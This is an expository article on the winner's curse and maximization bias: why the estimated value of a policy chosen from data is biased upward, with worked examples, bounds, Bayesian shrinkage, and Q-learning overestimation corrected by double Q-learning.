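# Dependence between a learned policy and the errors in its own value estimates

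## Why errors that average to zero for a fixed policy do not for a learned one

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which drug to give a patient with a certain history. To find a good policy, an analyst usually collects data, estimates from them how much reward each candidate policy would bring, and adopts the candidate with the highest estimate. The estimate for this learned policy is usually high partly because the policy is good and partly because sampling errors raised the estimate. The same data produced both the errors and the choice of policy, so the two are statistically dependent. An error that averages to zero for a policy fixed in advance therefore does not average to zero for the learned policy.

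Researchers in several fields have described this effect under different names. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, list work on auctions from 1971, on "post-decision surprise" among managers from 1984 and on the "optimizer's curse" from 2006. The most common name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the field's value, and that company overpays. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn policies from data on actions and their rewards, the usual name is maximization bias.

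### Policies, values and estimates

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows. There are S states, which describe the possible situations, and A actions. Taking action a in state s brings a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a next state, with probabilities P(· | s, a) that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value. The true value of a policy π, from a given starting state, is the average total of these discounted rewards:

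V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

No reward exceeds 1, so no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. At least one policy is best from every starting state, and π* denotes one such policy below.

One proof by Chen and colleagues uses an MDP small enough to solve on paper. It can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 each day it runs, runs again the next day with probability 0.9, and earns nothing after it breaks down. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Someone who does not know the breakdown rate can watch 100 transitions from the running state and use the observed frequency in place of the true probability. This gives an empirical model, and the value computed from it is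 the estimated value, V̂.

The estimation error is the estimated value minus the true value. An estimate is unbiased if this error averages to zero over imagined repetitions of the data collection. In the machine example, the observed frequency is unbiased, but the value computed from it is slightly biased because the formula curves upward. With 100 transitions, the computed value is about 0.11 too high on average, while its typical error is about 0.75. This bias does not come from selection, and it shrinks faster than the typical error as the data grow. The derivations below assume estimates that are exactly unbiased for every policy fixed in advance.

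### Two actions worked by hand

Suppose a problem has one state, one decision and two actions, and both actions have a true value of 0. The estimate for each action is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four possible datasets are equally likely.

| Error for action 1 | Error for action 2 | Error if the analyst fixed on action 1 beforehand | Error if the analyst takes the higher estimate |
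|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+0.5** |

The analyst who takes the higher estimate gets a low one only when both are low, which happens a quarter of the time. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, and the errors of the two actions still add up to zero on average. But the chosen action now has a mean error of +0.5 and the rejected action −0.5, and only the chosen action's value is reported.

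### The covariance behind the bias

The general rule takes three lines. Write π̂(a) for the probability that the learned policy gives to action a, and ε_a for the error in the estimate of that action. The estimated value of π̂ minus its true value is Σ_a π̂(a)ε_a. Both factors in each product depend on the data, so the average of the product is

E[π̂(a)ε_a] = E[π̂(a)] · E[ε_a] + Cov(π̂(a), ε_a).

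If each error has mean zero, the first term on the right disappears, and summing over the actions leaves

E[Σ_a π̂(a)ε_a] = Σ_a Cov(π̂(a), ε_a).

Dropping an error term from a proof because "it averages to zero" means setting the left-hand side to zero. That step is sound when π̂ is independent of the errors, as it is when the policy is learned from separate data or fixed in advance, which makes π̂(a) a constant. The step fails when π̂(a) tends to be large where ε_a is large. In the two-action example, with ties settled by a coin toss, each covariance is 1/4, and the two sum to the 0.5 in the table. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, write the bias of an estimated treatment policy in the same form, as the expected sum of π̂ times the prediction error, and point out that it can be nonzero even if the prediction errors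 have mean zero.

A covariance can of course be negative: an analyst who perversely took the lower estimate would understate its value by 0.5. For a policy that maximises the estimated value, though, the total cannot be negative. In every dataset V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π*), because π̂ is the maximiser. Averaging over datasets gives

E[V̂(π̂)] ≥ E[V̂(π*)] = V(π*) ≥ E[V(π̂)].

So the selected policy's estimated value is on average at least as high as the best policy's true value, while the selected policy's true value is at most that high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same result for minimising a cost, where the estimated cost is too low on average.

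The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers a single list of value estimates for m actions that all have the same true value. If the errors sum to zero but are not all zero, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)), where C is the mean squared error of the list.

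Dependence also comes in degrees. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the average error of a selected estimate by σ√(2I). Here σ measures the spread of the individual errors, and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which is to say how much the estimates reveal about which option the analyst will pick. If the choice is independent of the estimates, I is zero and so is the bias. In the two-action example, with ties settled by a coin, the bound works out at 0.83 against a true bias of 0.5. It fits the intuition that some ways of peeking at data are worse than others. A researcher who looks at the average activity of all genes before deciding which weeks to compare should bias the result less than one who scans 2,000 genes and reports the one with the strongest correlation. (How the bias grows with the number of options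 is the subject of the next section.)

### An overstated value and a bad choice

In the two-action example, selection does not harm the decision, because both actions are worth 0. Only the reported value is wrong, and it is 0.5 too high on average. Regret, the true value lost by using the chosen policy instead of the best one, is a separate quantity that can appear once the actions differ in true value. The next table keeps the same ±1 errors and raises the true value of action 1, leaving action 2 at 0.

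| True value of action 1 | How often the analyst picks action 2 | Average overstatement | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | half the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | a quarter of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | a quarter of the time | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 3 | never | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 3, the errors can no longer change the ranking. The choice is then the same in every dataset, so its covariance with the errors is zero, and so are the overstatement and the regret. At smaller gaps, the overstatement stays at 0.5 while the regret ranges from zero to nearly 0.5. The size of the overstatement is therefore not enough to determine how bad the decision was.

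Van Hasselt and colleagues give another case in which overestimating values causes no regret. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions does not change, so the policy does not change either. They add that real errors are rarely so uniform.

Correcting the overstatement does not reduce the regret. If an analyst subtracted 0.5 from the winner's value in the first three rows of the table, the report would be right on average, but the analyst would still pick the wrong action exactly as often. Bastani and colleagues (2025) criticize the published corrections for the winner's curse because the corrections remove optimism from the evaluation but cannot help find a better policy if the learned one is ineffective. Regret can also occur without overstatement. Someone who ignores the data and tosses a coin reports an unbiased value and loses half the gap on average.

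### The decomposition that most proofs start from

A proof that a learned policy is nearly optimal has to bound V(π*) − V(π̂). Chen and colleagues begin, as most such proofs do, by adding and subtracting the estimated values of both policies:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value of all policies. Dropping it leaves

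V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The remaining terms are the estimation errors at two policies, the best one, π*, and the learned one, π̂. They look alike but need different treatment. π* is unknown, but the true MDP determines it, so it would be the same whatever data the analyst had drawn. This makes it fixed in the sense used in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is that it is independent of the estimated transition probabilities. Standard results on the accuracy of an estimated value therefore apply to the bracket with π*, but not to the bracket with π̂, because π̂ changes with the data. Chen and colleagues prove a sharp accuracy guarantee for fixed policies and use it for π*, but they need a separate argument for π̂.

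Because the bracket with π* averages to zero over datasets, the inequality also implies that the average regret of an analyst who maximises unbiased estimates is at most the average overstatement. In the row with a gap of 1.9, regret is close to that limit. Low average overstatement therefore guarantees low average regret for this kind of analyst, but regret can be either high or low when overstatement is high.

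### Tools for bounding the error

A concentration inequality bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true mean. The simplest, Hoeffding's, says that the average of N samples of a quantity between 0 and B is within B√(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For B = 1, a thousand samples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.043. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound when the variance is small. Chen and colleagues state both with the explicit condition that the function being averaged is independent of the samples. A contrived example shows why this condition is needed. Suppose that 10,000 next states are equally likely and an analyst draws 1,000 of them, then defines a function equal to 1 on every state drawn and 0 elsewhere. Its sample average is 1 but its true mean is at most 0.1, so the error is at least 0.9, more than twenty times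 the Hoeffding bound for a function chosen beforehand. The value function of a learned policy is much less extreme, but it is also computed from the sample, so the inequality does not directly apply to it.

The union bound restores protection by covering every candidate at once. If each of M statements fails with probability at most δ/M, then all M hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's bound then covers M functions if log(2/δ) is replaced with log(2M/δ). The functions must be listed before the data arrive, but the analyst may pick any of them afterwards. For 1,000 functions, the bound in the example above widens only from 0.043 to 0.073. But with 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign one action to each state, and keeping the same width for all of these policies takes about 63 times as many samples as for one. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence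 in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this argument to tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, in which the policy may differ from step to step and there are A^(HS) deterministic policies. Apart from a factor common to both, the number of episodes needed rises from the order of H²/ε² for one fixed policy to H³S/ε² for all of them, where ε is the allowed error. The second figure is too large by a factor of S because the union bound also guards against policies that no dataset was likely to select.

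Sample splitting avoids the dependence by using one part of the data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it. The errors in the second part are independent of the choice, so every covariance in the identity is zero and the reported value is unbiased. However, each step has less data. The middle bracket of the decomposition drops out because π̂ maximises the same V̂ that appears in the other two, but π̂ need not maximise an estimate made from fresh data. A held-out sample can therefore give an unbiased estimate of π̂'s value without showing that π̂ is close to the best policy. Splitting also does not help if the errors do not average to zero for a fixed policy. Bastani and colleagues (2026) show that when the predictive model used for evaluation is biased, the reported value can remain biased even with four separate samples, two for training the models, one for optimising the policy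 and one for evaluating it.

Researchers usually compare methods by sample complexity, the number of samples a method needs to come within ε of the target with high probability. Chen and colleagues give a bound for planning in an empirical model when samples are available on request for every state and action. Finding a near-optimal policy this way takes a total on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and they give a matching lower bound for any method. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, and doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), multiplies it by eight.

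*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines burn-in as the smallest sample size at which an algorithm is sample-optimal. Two guarantees can give the same accuracy for huge samples but begin to apply at very different sample sizes. Chen and colleagues describe how successive proofs lowered this threshold for planning in an empirical model. A 2013 analysis required on the order of S²A/(1−γ)² samples in total, one from 2019 required SA/(1−γ)², and one from 2020 required SA/(1−γ), below which no method can reliably do better than guessing. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and an effective horizon of 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these thresholds are a hundred billion, a hundred million and one million samples. The planning procedure stayed essentially the same. The improvements came from handling the dependence between π̂ and the data more carefully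 through leave-one-out analysis, which compares the learned object with a near-copy built without one block of the data.

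## Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

The bias in the two-action example grows as the analyst compares more options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three alternatives whose true values are all 0. Each estimate is unbiased, independent of the other two and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that alternative overstates its value by an average of 0.85. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If three investments are equally good and the estimate for each has a standard deviation of $2 million, the one with the highest estimate will on average bring in $1.7 million less than estimated.

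Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives this shift from the distribution of the maximum. If each of K independent estimates lies below a value v with probability F(v), the highest lies below v with probability F(v)ᴷ, because all K must lie below it. When the options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest of three estimates is too low one time in eight, and the highest of ten about one time in a thousand.

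Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise", meaning the realised value minus the estimate, from Harrison and March's *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). They also cite a 1974 note by Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investments, and a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding. In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, whereas Smith and Winkler's analyst estimates the values of many objects. The mathematics is similar, and the number of competitors matters in both. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarises a review of auction research in which groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. The review also covers the 1969 sale of oil leases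 on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The gap shows that the bids differed widely, but it does not prove that the winners overpaid.

### How fast the bias grows

The average of the highest of K normal errors has no simple formula for general K, but a short argument bounds it. Suppose that no error has heavier tails than a normal variable with standard deviation σ, in the sense that E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Normal errors satisfy this condition, as do bounded errors for a suitable σ. Then for any λ > 0,

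exp(λE[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(λ max ε)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(λεᵢ)] ≤ K exp(λ²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K)/σ, where the bound becomes

E[max ε] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

The error of the selected option cannot exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to the selection bias whatever the true values are. The proof does not assume that the errors are independent. The table compares the bound with the actual bias for independent normal errors, equal true values and σ = 1.

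| Number of options K | Average overstatement | Bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound exceeds the bias by about 75% for three options and by 8% for a million. The bias grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles it, and collecting about 4.4 times as many samples per option undoes the increase.

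Averaging over many decisions does not remove the bias. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a 2007 paper about a decision tree, which Gelman, Rogard and Lu wrote independently of Smith and Winkler. Chance first determines which of many situations arises, and the analyst then picks whichever of two options has the higher estimate. Random errors in different situations tend to cancel, but the selection bias is upward in every situation. If the two options are always equally good and the errors are normal, the estimated value of the whole tree is too high on average by 0.56 times the standard deviation of a single estimate, however many situations there are.

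### Unequal options and shared errors

The overstatement is largest when the true values are equal, because the analyst then always selects the option with the largest error. Smith and Winkler also spread the three true values to −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. The overstatements they published in 2006 came from a faulty simulation, and their correction (2007) replaced them.

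| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Average overstatement (corrected) | Figure published in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The overstatement falls as the options' true values move further apart, but much more slowly than the original figures implied. With Δ = 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three-quarters of the time but still overstates its value by more than half a standard deviation.

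An error common to all the estimates leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, estimates for several ways of developing one oil field share an error if they all use the same wrong figure for the amount of oil in the ground. In the two-action example with errors of ±1, perfectly correlated errors remove the selection bias, because the estimates are equally likely to be both high or both low. Perfect negative correlation raises the bias from 0.5 to 1, because one of the two estimates is always high. For normal errors with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, the bias is √(1−ρ) times its value under independence. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias for three equally good options is 0.60 instead of 0.85.

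A shared error can still make the reported value wrong if it does not average to zero, so *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adds the error's mean to the overstatement as a separate term. Systematic errors that differ between options are worse because, as *Decision System Engineering* points out, the analyst then selects on bias as well as noise. For example, a project with an optimistic sponsor is more likely to be chosen, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

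### A bound that depends on how the analyst chooses

The bound σ√(2 ln K) is the same whether the options are nearly tied or far apart. Russo and Zou's bound, σ√(2I), replaces ln K with I, the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. If the estimates alone determine the choice, I equals the entropy of the choice, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of picking option i. Entropy reaches its maximum, ln K, when all options are equally likely to be picked, and the two bounds are then equal.

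In Smith and Winkler's example with Δ = 1, the three options win with probabilities of about 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.71, which lowers the bound from 1.48 to 1.19, while the true bias is 0.54. With Δ = 2, the bound is 0.75 and the bias is 0.21. Like the bias, the bound shrinks as the options separate, but it remains loose. For equally good options with independent normal errors, the bound approaches the exact bias as K grows.

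The information bound also covers ways of choosing other than taking the maximum. If an analyst ranks 1,000 equally good options and reports one of the top ten at random instead of the top one, the information falls from ln 1,000 to ln 100, and the bound falls from 3.72 to 3.03. Even a choice that depends heavily on the data can leave the estimate unbiased. For example, if biomarker measurements are independent and normal, an analyst can pick the biomarker with the largest sample variance and report its sample mean without bias, because the sample mean and variance of normal data are independent.

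Russo and Zou also examine randomised selection, in which the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its estimate. They simulated 1,000 real effects among 100,000 null ones and selected 100 each time. Randomisation reduced the bias substantially. It found real effects about as reliably as picking the highest estimates when those effects were strong, but found fewer when they were of intermediate strength.

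### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy starts from what the analyst knows when choosing. The estimates V₁, …, V_K are unbiased given the true values μ₁, …, μ_K, that is, E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ, but the analyst knows V, not μ. "The key issue here is proper conditioning," they write, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject.

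Their procedure requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes the true values before the study. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates, which gives a posterior mean mᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] for each option, and picks the option i* with the highest posterior mean. Once V is known, i* is known too, so learning that this option won adds no information. It follows that

E[μ_{i*} | V] = m_{i*}.

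Averaging over datasets shows that m_{i*} − μ_{i*} has mean zero. The raw errors are still correlated with the choice, but the error of the posterior mean averages to zero within every possible dataset, so no rule that chooses from the data alone can favour options with a positive error. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, quote Philip Dawid's 1994 statement of this point, that posterior distributions "are already fully conditioned on the data".

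An example by Stephen Senn, which Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, recounts, shows how large the adjustment can be. A company tests several drug compounds. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate has an error variance of 4. The estimates are then much more spread out than the effects, with a total variance of 5. The general formula for the posterior mean is

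prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean),

which here is one fifth of the estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With ten compounds, the highest estimate is 3.44 on average. One fifth of that is 0.69, which is also the average true effect of the winning compound. Without shrinkage, the company would overstate the winner's effect by 2.75.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of compounds that the prior describes, but not necessarily for a particular set. If all ten compounds are worthless, the highest estimate averages 3.08, and the shrunken value of 0.62 is still too high. Under the prior, enough other sets have a really good winner to offset this error in the average.

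### When the prior is wrong

The next table uses the same ten compounds and error variance of 4, but the analyst starts from a mistaken prior. All figures are averages.

| Analyst's mistake | Reported effect of the winner | True effect of the winner | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Assumes a prior variance of 4, not 1 | 1.72 | 0.69 | +1.03 |
| Assumes a prior variance of 0.25, not 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.49 |
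| Assumes a prior mean of 0 when it is 2 | 1.09 | 2.69 | −1.60 |

A very wide prior corrects almost nothing, because the formula leaves each estimate close to its raw value. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2020) discusses an example of Dawid's in which someone reports an estimate only if it is positive. If the true value is far above zero, this rule hardly distorts the result. A wide prior centred on zero gives most of its weight to values far from zero, so it leads to little adjustment even when the true value is small. Dawid concluded that such cases reveal a badly chosen prior, not a fault in Bayes' rule.

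Shrinking each estimate separately can also fail when the options' true effects are correlated. Lu and Deng revisit a second example by Senn, with ten compounds whose true effects share half their variance, as might happen if they belong to one chemical class. Suppose the highest estimate is 3.25. Shrinking it alone gives 0.65, but winners with that estimate have an average true effect of only 0.40. The other nine estimates are all lower, which is evidence that the class as a whole is weaker than one would infer from the winner alone. Applying Bayes' rule to all ten estimates together accounts for that evidence and removes the selection bias.

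A correct prior is not enough if selection hides part of the data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give the example of a company that tests the same change to a recommender system several times and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed a threshold. The analysis must then include the threshold. If the company instead tests a different change each time and estimates the effects of the changes it launches, the ordinary posterior needs no adjustment.

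Analysts often estimate the prior from the spread of many past results, a method called empirical Bayes. Mudd and colleagues at Meta simulated what happens when its assumptions fail. With a correct normal prior, shrinkage removed the selection bias. But when the true effects had very heavy tails, meaning that a few were far larger than would be likely under a normal distribution, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction because it pulled the rare large successes too far towards the average.

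Their alternative, hybrid shrinkage, corrects extreme estimates less. When the prior variance and error variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage lowers an estimate of 2 by 1 and an estimate of 10 by 5, while the hybrid method lowers them by about 0.9 and 0.4. For 167 experiments that Meta ran and then repeated on new samples, the raw estimates missed the repeat results by 0.00128 on average, ordinary shrinkage by 0.00112 and the hybrid method by 0.00101. The repeat results also contain sampling noise, so even the true effects would not match them exactly. The hybrid method's gain depends on large estimates often reflecting real effects. If they come mostly from noise, correcting them less brings back part of the winner's curse.

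### Three meanings of the winner's curse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that researchers have used the name for two different biases. The "selective" winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the true value of the option that won, which is the overstatement discussed so far. The "global" winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. Subtracting one from the other leaves regret:

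selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

| Average of | Three options with Δ = 1 | Ten compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Global winner's curse | 0.22 | 1.90 |
| Selective winner's curse | 0.54 | 2.75 |
| Regret | 0.32 | 0.85 |

The distinction may explain the error in Smith and Winkler's original figures. At every separation in the table of corrected results, the 2006 figure is within about 0.01 of the global winner's curse. The faulty simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the value of the option that won.

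An estimate of the winner should have no selective bias if it is used to forecast what the chosen option will deliver, and no global bias if it is used to judge how good the best option is. It can't be free of both biases unless average regret is zero. In the compound example, 0.69 is the right forecast for the compound the company will sell, but the best of the ten has an average effect of 1.54.

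A correction can also increase regret. For two treatments whose true means differ by d, Berman and colleagues give the average regret as

d × Φ(−d/s),

where s is the standard error of the difference between the two sample means and Φ is the normal distribution function. The second factor is the chance that sampling errors reverse the ranking. Take 20 people per treatment and a gap of half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. If the analyst chooses with all the data, regret averages 0.028 standard deviations and the winner's value is overstated by 0.036. Sample splitting with equal halves removes the overstatement, but regret rises to 0.066. The increase in regret is about as large as the bias that splitting removed.

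In their simulations with two treatments and 20 to 100 people, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting reduced bias the most. This method splits the data in half, uses each half to evaluate the winner from the other half, and averages the two results. When the treatments differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was preferable because there was little bias to remove. They also preferred it for minimising regret whenever the treatments differed. Some resampling corrections made the winner look worse than it was. Corrections can also add variance, so a company that wants to replace a well-tested default may no longer be able to tell whether the new treatment is an improvement.

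### When a correction changes the choice

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if all options have the same prior and equally precise estimates, because it pulls each estimate towards the same point by the same proportion. The company in the compound example would sell the same compound with or without shrinkage. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled with its exact content, 50 coins. Each of nine other boxes is labeled with its true number of coins plus the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. The highest of these nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins.

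Whether shrinkage leads to the right box depends on the prior. The difference between two such dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2. If an analyst expects boxes to hold 45 coins with a standard deviation of 4, and treats the dice errors as normally distributed, the estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 47.9, so the box with 50 is the better choice. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation above about 5.8 would still pick the box labelled 60. Here a mistaken prior leads to regret as well as a wrong forecast.

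Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian solution does not explain where the analyst gets the necessary distributions. In his alternative, robust satisficing, the analyst sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. An option's tolerance is its estimate minus the required value, divided by a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If 45 coins are enough, the exact box has unlimited tolerance, while the box labelled 60 can fall short if its error exceeds 15. If the analyst needs 55 coins, the exact box is certain to fall short, so the noisy one is the better choice. The method avoids a prior, but the choice depends on the required value.

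## Q-learning and its overestimated values

In the examples so far, the analyst selects once and then reports the result. Q-learning, a widely used method that Watkins introduced in 1989, selects an action at every update. It uses the selected action's value to update the estimates that later selections compare, so a bias in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

The method estimates optimal action values. Q*(s, a) is the average discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values solve the Bellman equation

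Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

in which the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could solve it by repeated substitution. Q-learning uses one sampled next state in place of the sum. It starts from a table Q of guesses and changes the entry for (s, a) to

(1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

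The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the two entries for the next state are 4 and 6, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the entry rises to 5.14. Q-learning needs no estimate of the transition probabilities, which saves memory. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million.

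### Where the mean-zero argument stops working

Let Q_{t−1} be the table before update t, and V_{t−1}(s) its highest entry in state s. The table depends on all the earlier data, but the next state in update t is a fresh draw. Given the past, the table is fixed, so the target has mean exactly r + γPV_{t−1}, where P averages over the true transition probabilities. The noise in the target at this step therefore has mean zero given the past. Errors with this property form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding and Freedman inequalities bound their sums roughly as Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities bound sums of independent samples.

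However, the target is unbiased for a quantity computed from the current table, not for Q*. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, write the error Δ_t = Q_t − Q* as

Δ_t = (1 − η)Δ_{t−1} + ηγ[P(V_{t−1} − V*) + (P_t − P)V_{t−1}],

where V*(s) is the highest Q* value in state s, and P_t puts all the probability on the sampled next state. The second term in the brackets is the fresh noise. The first brings in errors already stored in the table, and it lies between two averages of them:

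P^{π*}Δ_{t−1} ≤ P(V_{t−1} − V*) ≤ P^{π_{t−1}}Δ_{t−1}.

Here P^π averages the stored errors over the next states, using the action that π chooses in each. The lower bound uses the best policy π*, which does not depend on the data. The upper bound uses π_{t−1}, which takes the action with the highest entry, often one that is highest because its stored error is positive. Noise that averages to zero when it enters the table can therefore become a positive bias when a later update takes the maximum over the noisy entries. The decomposition of regret uses the same two policies, one fixed and one learned.

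### The overestimate in one update and in many

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a simple case. Suppose that the m actions in the next state all have the same true value, and that their entries have independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. Each error equals 2εU − ε, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of m such uniform variables is below x with probability xᵐ, so it averages m/(m+1). The highest error therefore averages

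2εm/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1),

and the update multiplies it by γ. The target is too high on average by γε(m−1)/(m+1). With four actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54.

If the next state's entries are already too high by b on average, the new target is too high by 0.54 + 0.9b. When every state has four equally good actions and errors of the same size recur in each round of updates, the overestimate is 0.54 after one full round, 2.2 after five and 3.5 after ten, and it approaches 0.54/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible true value is 10, so errors of at most 10% of that value lead to an overestimate approaching 54% of it. With γ = 0.99, errors of at most 1% of the largest possible value can lead to an overestimate approaching 59% of it.

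This is close to a worst case, because equal true values maximise the bias. Errors of constant size are realistic when a neural network approximates the values, but not when a table stores them and the learning rate falls over time. If every entry is updated infinitely often and the learning rate falls suitably, the table converges to Q*, so the overestimation shrinks to zero.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that added mean-zero normal noise to the next state's values whenever the algorithm computed a target. Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones. It still learned faster than SARSA, a related method that averages over the actions its policy would take instead of using the maximum.

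*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) shows how uneven overestimation can mislead the learner. From a start state, the learner can go left or right. Each side offers several actions with normally distributed rewards, and the left side has the higher mean. If the left has two actions with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and the right has ten with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 3, the highest sample average on the right exceeds the highest on the left, on average, until each action has about 410 samples. In general, the bias falls only as the inverse square root of the number of samples per action.

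### Selecting with one table and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) addresses the bias with a form of sample splitting. Take two independent sets of unbiased estimates, A and B, for options with true values μ₁, …, μ_m. Set A determines the selected option i*, and set B provides its estimated value. Since B is independent of i*,

E[B_{i*}] = Σᵢ P(i* = i) E[Bᵢ] = Σᵢ P(i* = i) μᵢ ≤ max μᵢ.

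This double estimator cannot overestimate on average. It underestimates on average if choosing with set A alone sometimes gives an inferior option, and the shortfall equals the average regret of that choice.

In Berman and colleagues' terms, sample splitting removes the selective bias, but the Bellman equation requires an estimate without global bias. The earlier example of two actions with errors of ±1 shows the difference. Action 2 is worth 0, and each set contains one estimate per action, so the double estimator uses twice as much data as the single estimator.

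| True value of action 1 | Average error of the single maximum | Average error of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.9 | +0.025 | −0.475 |
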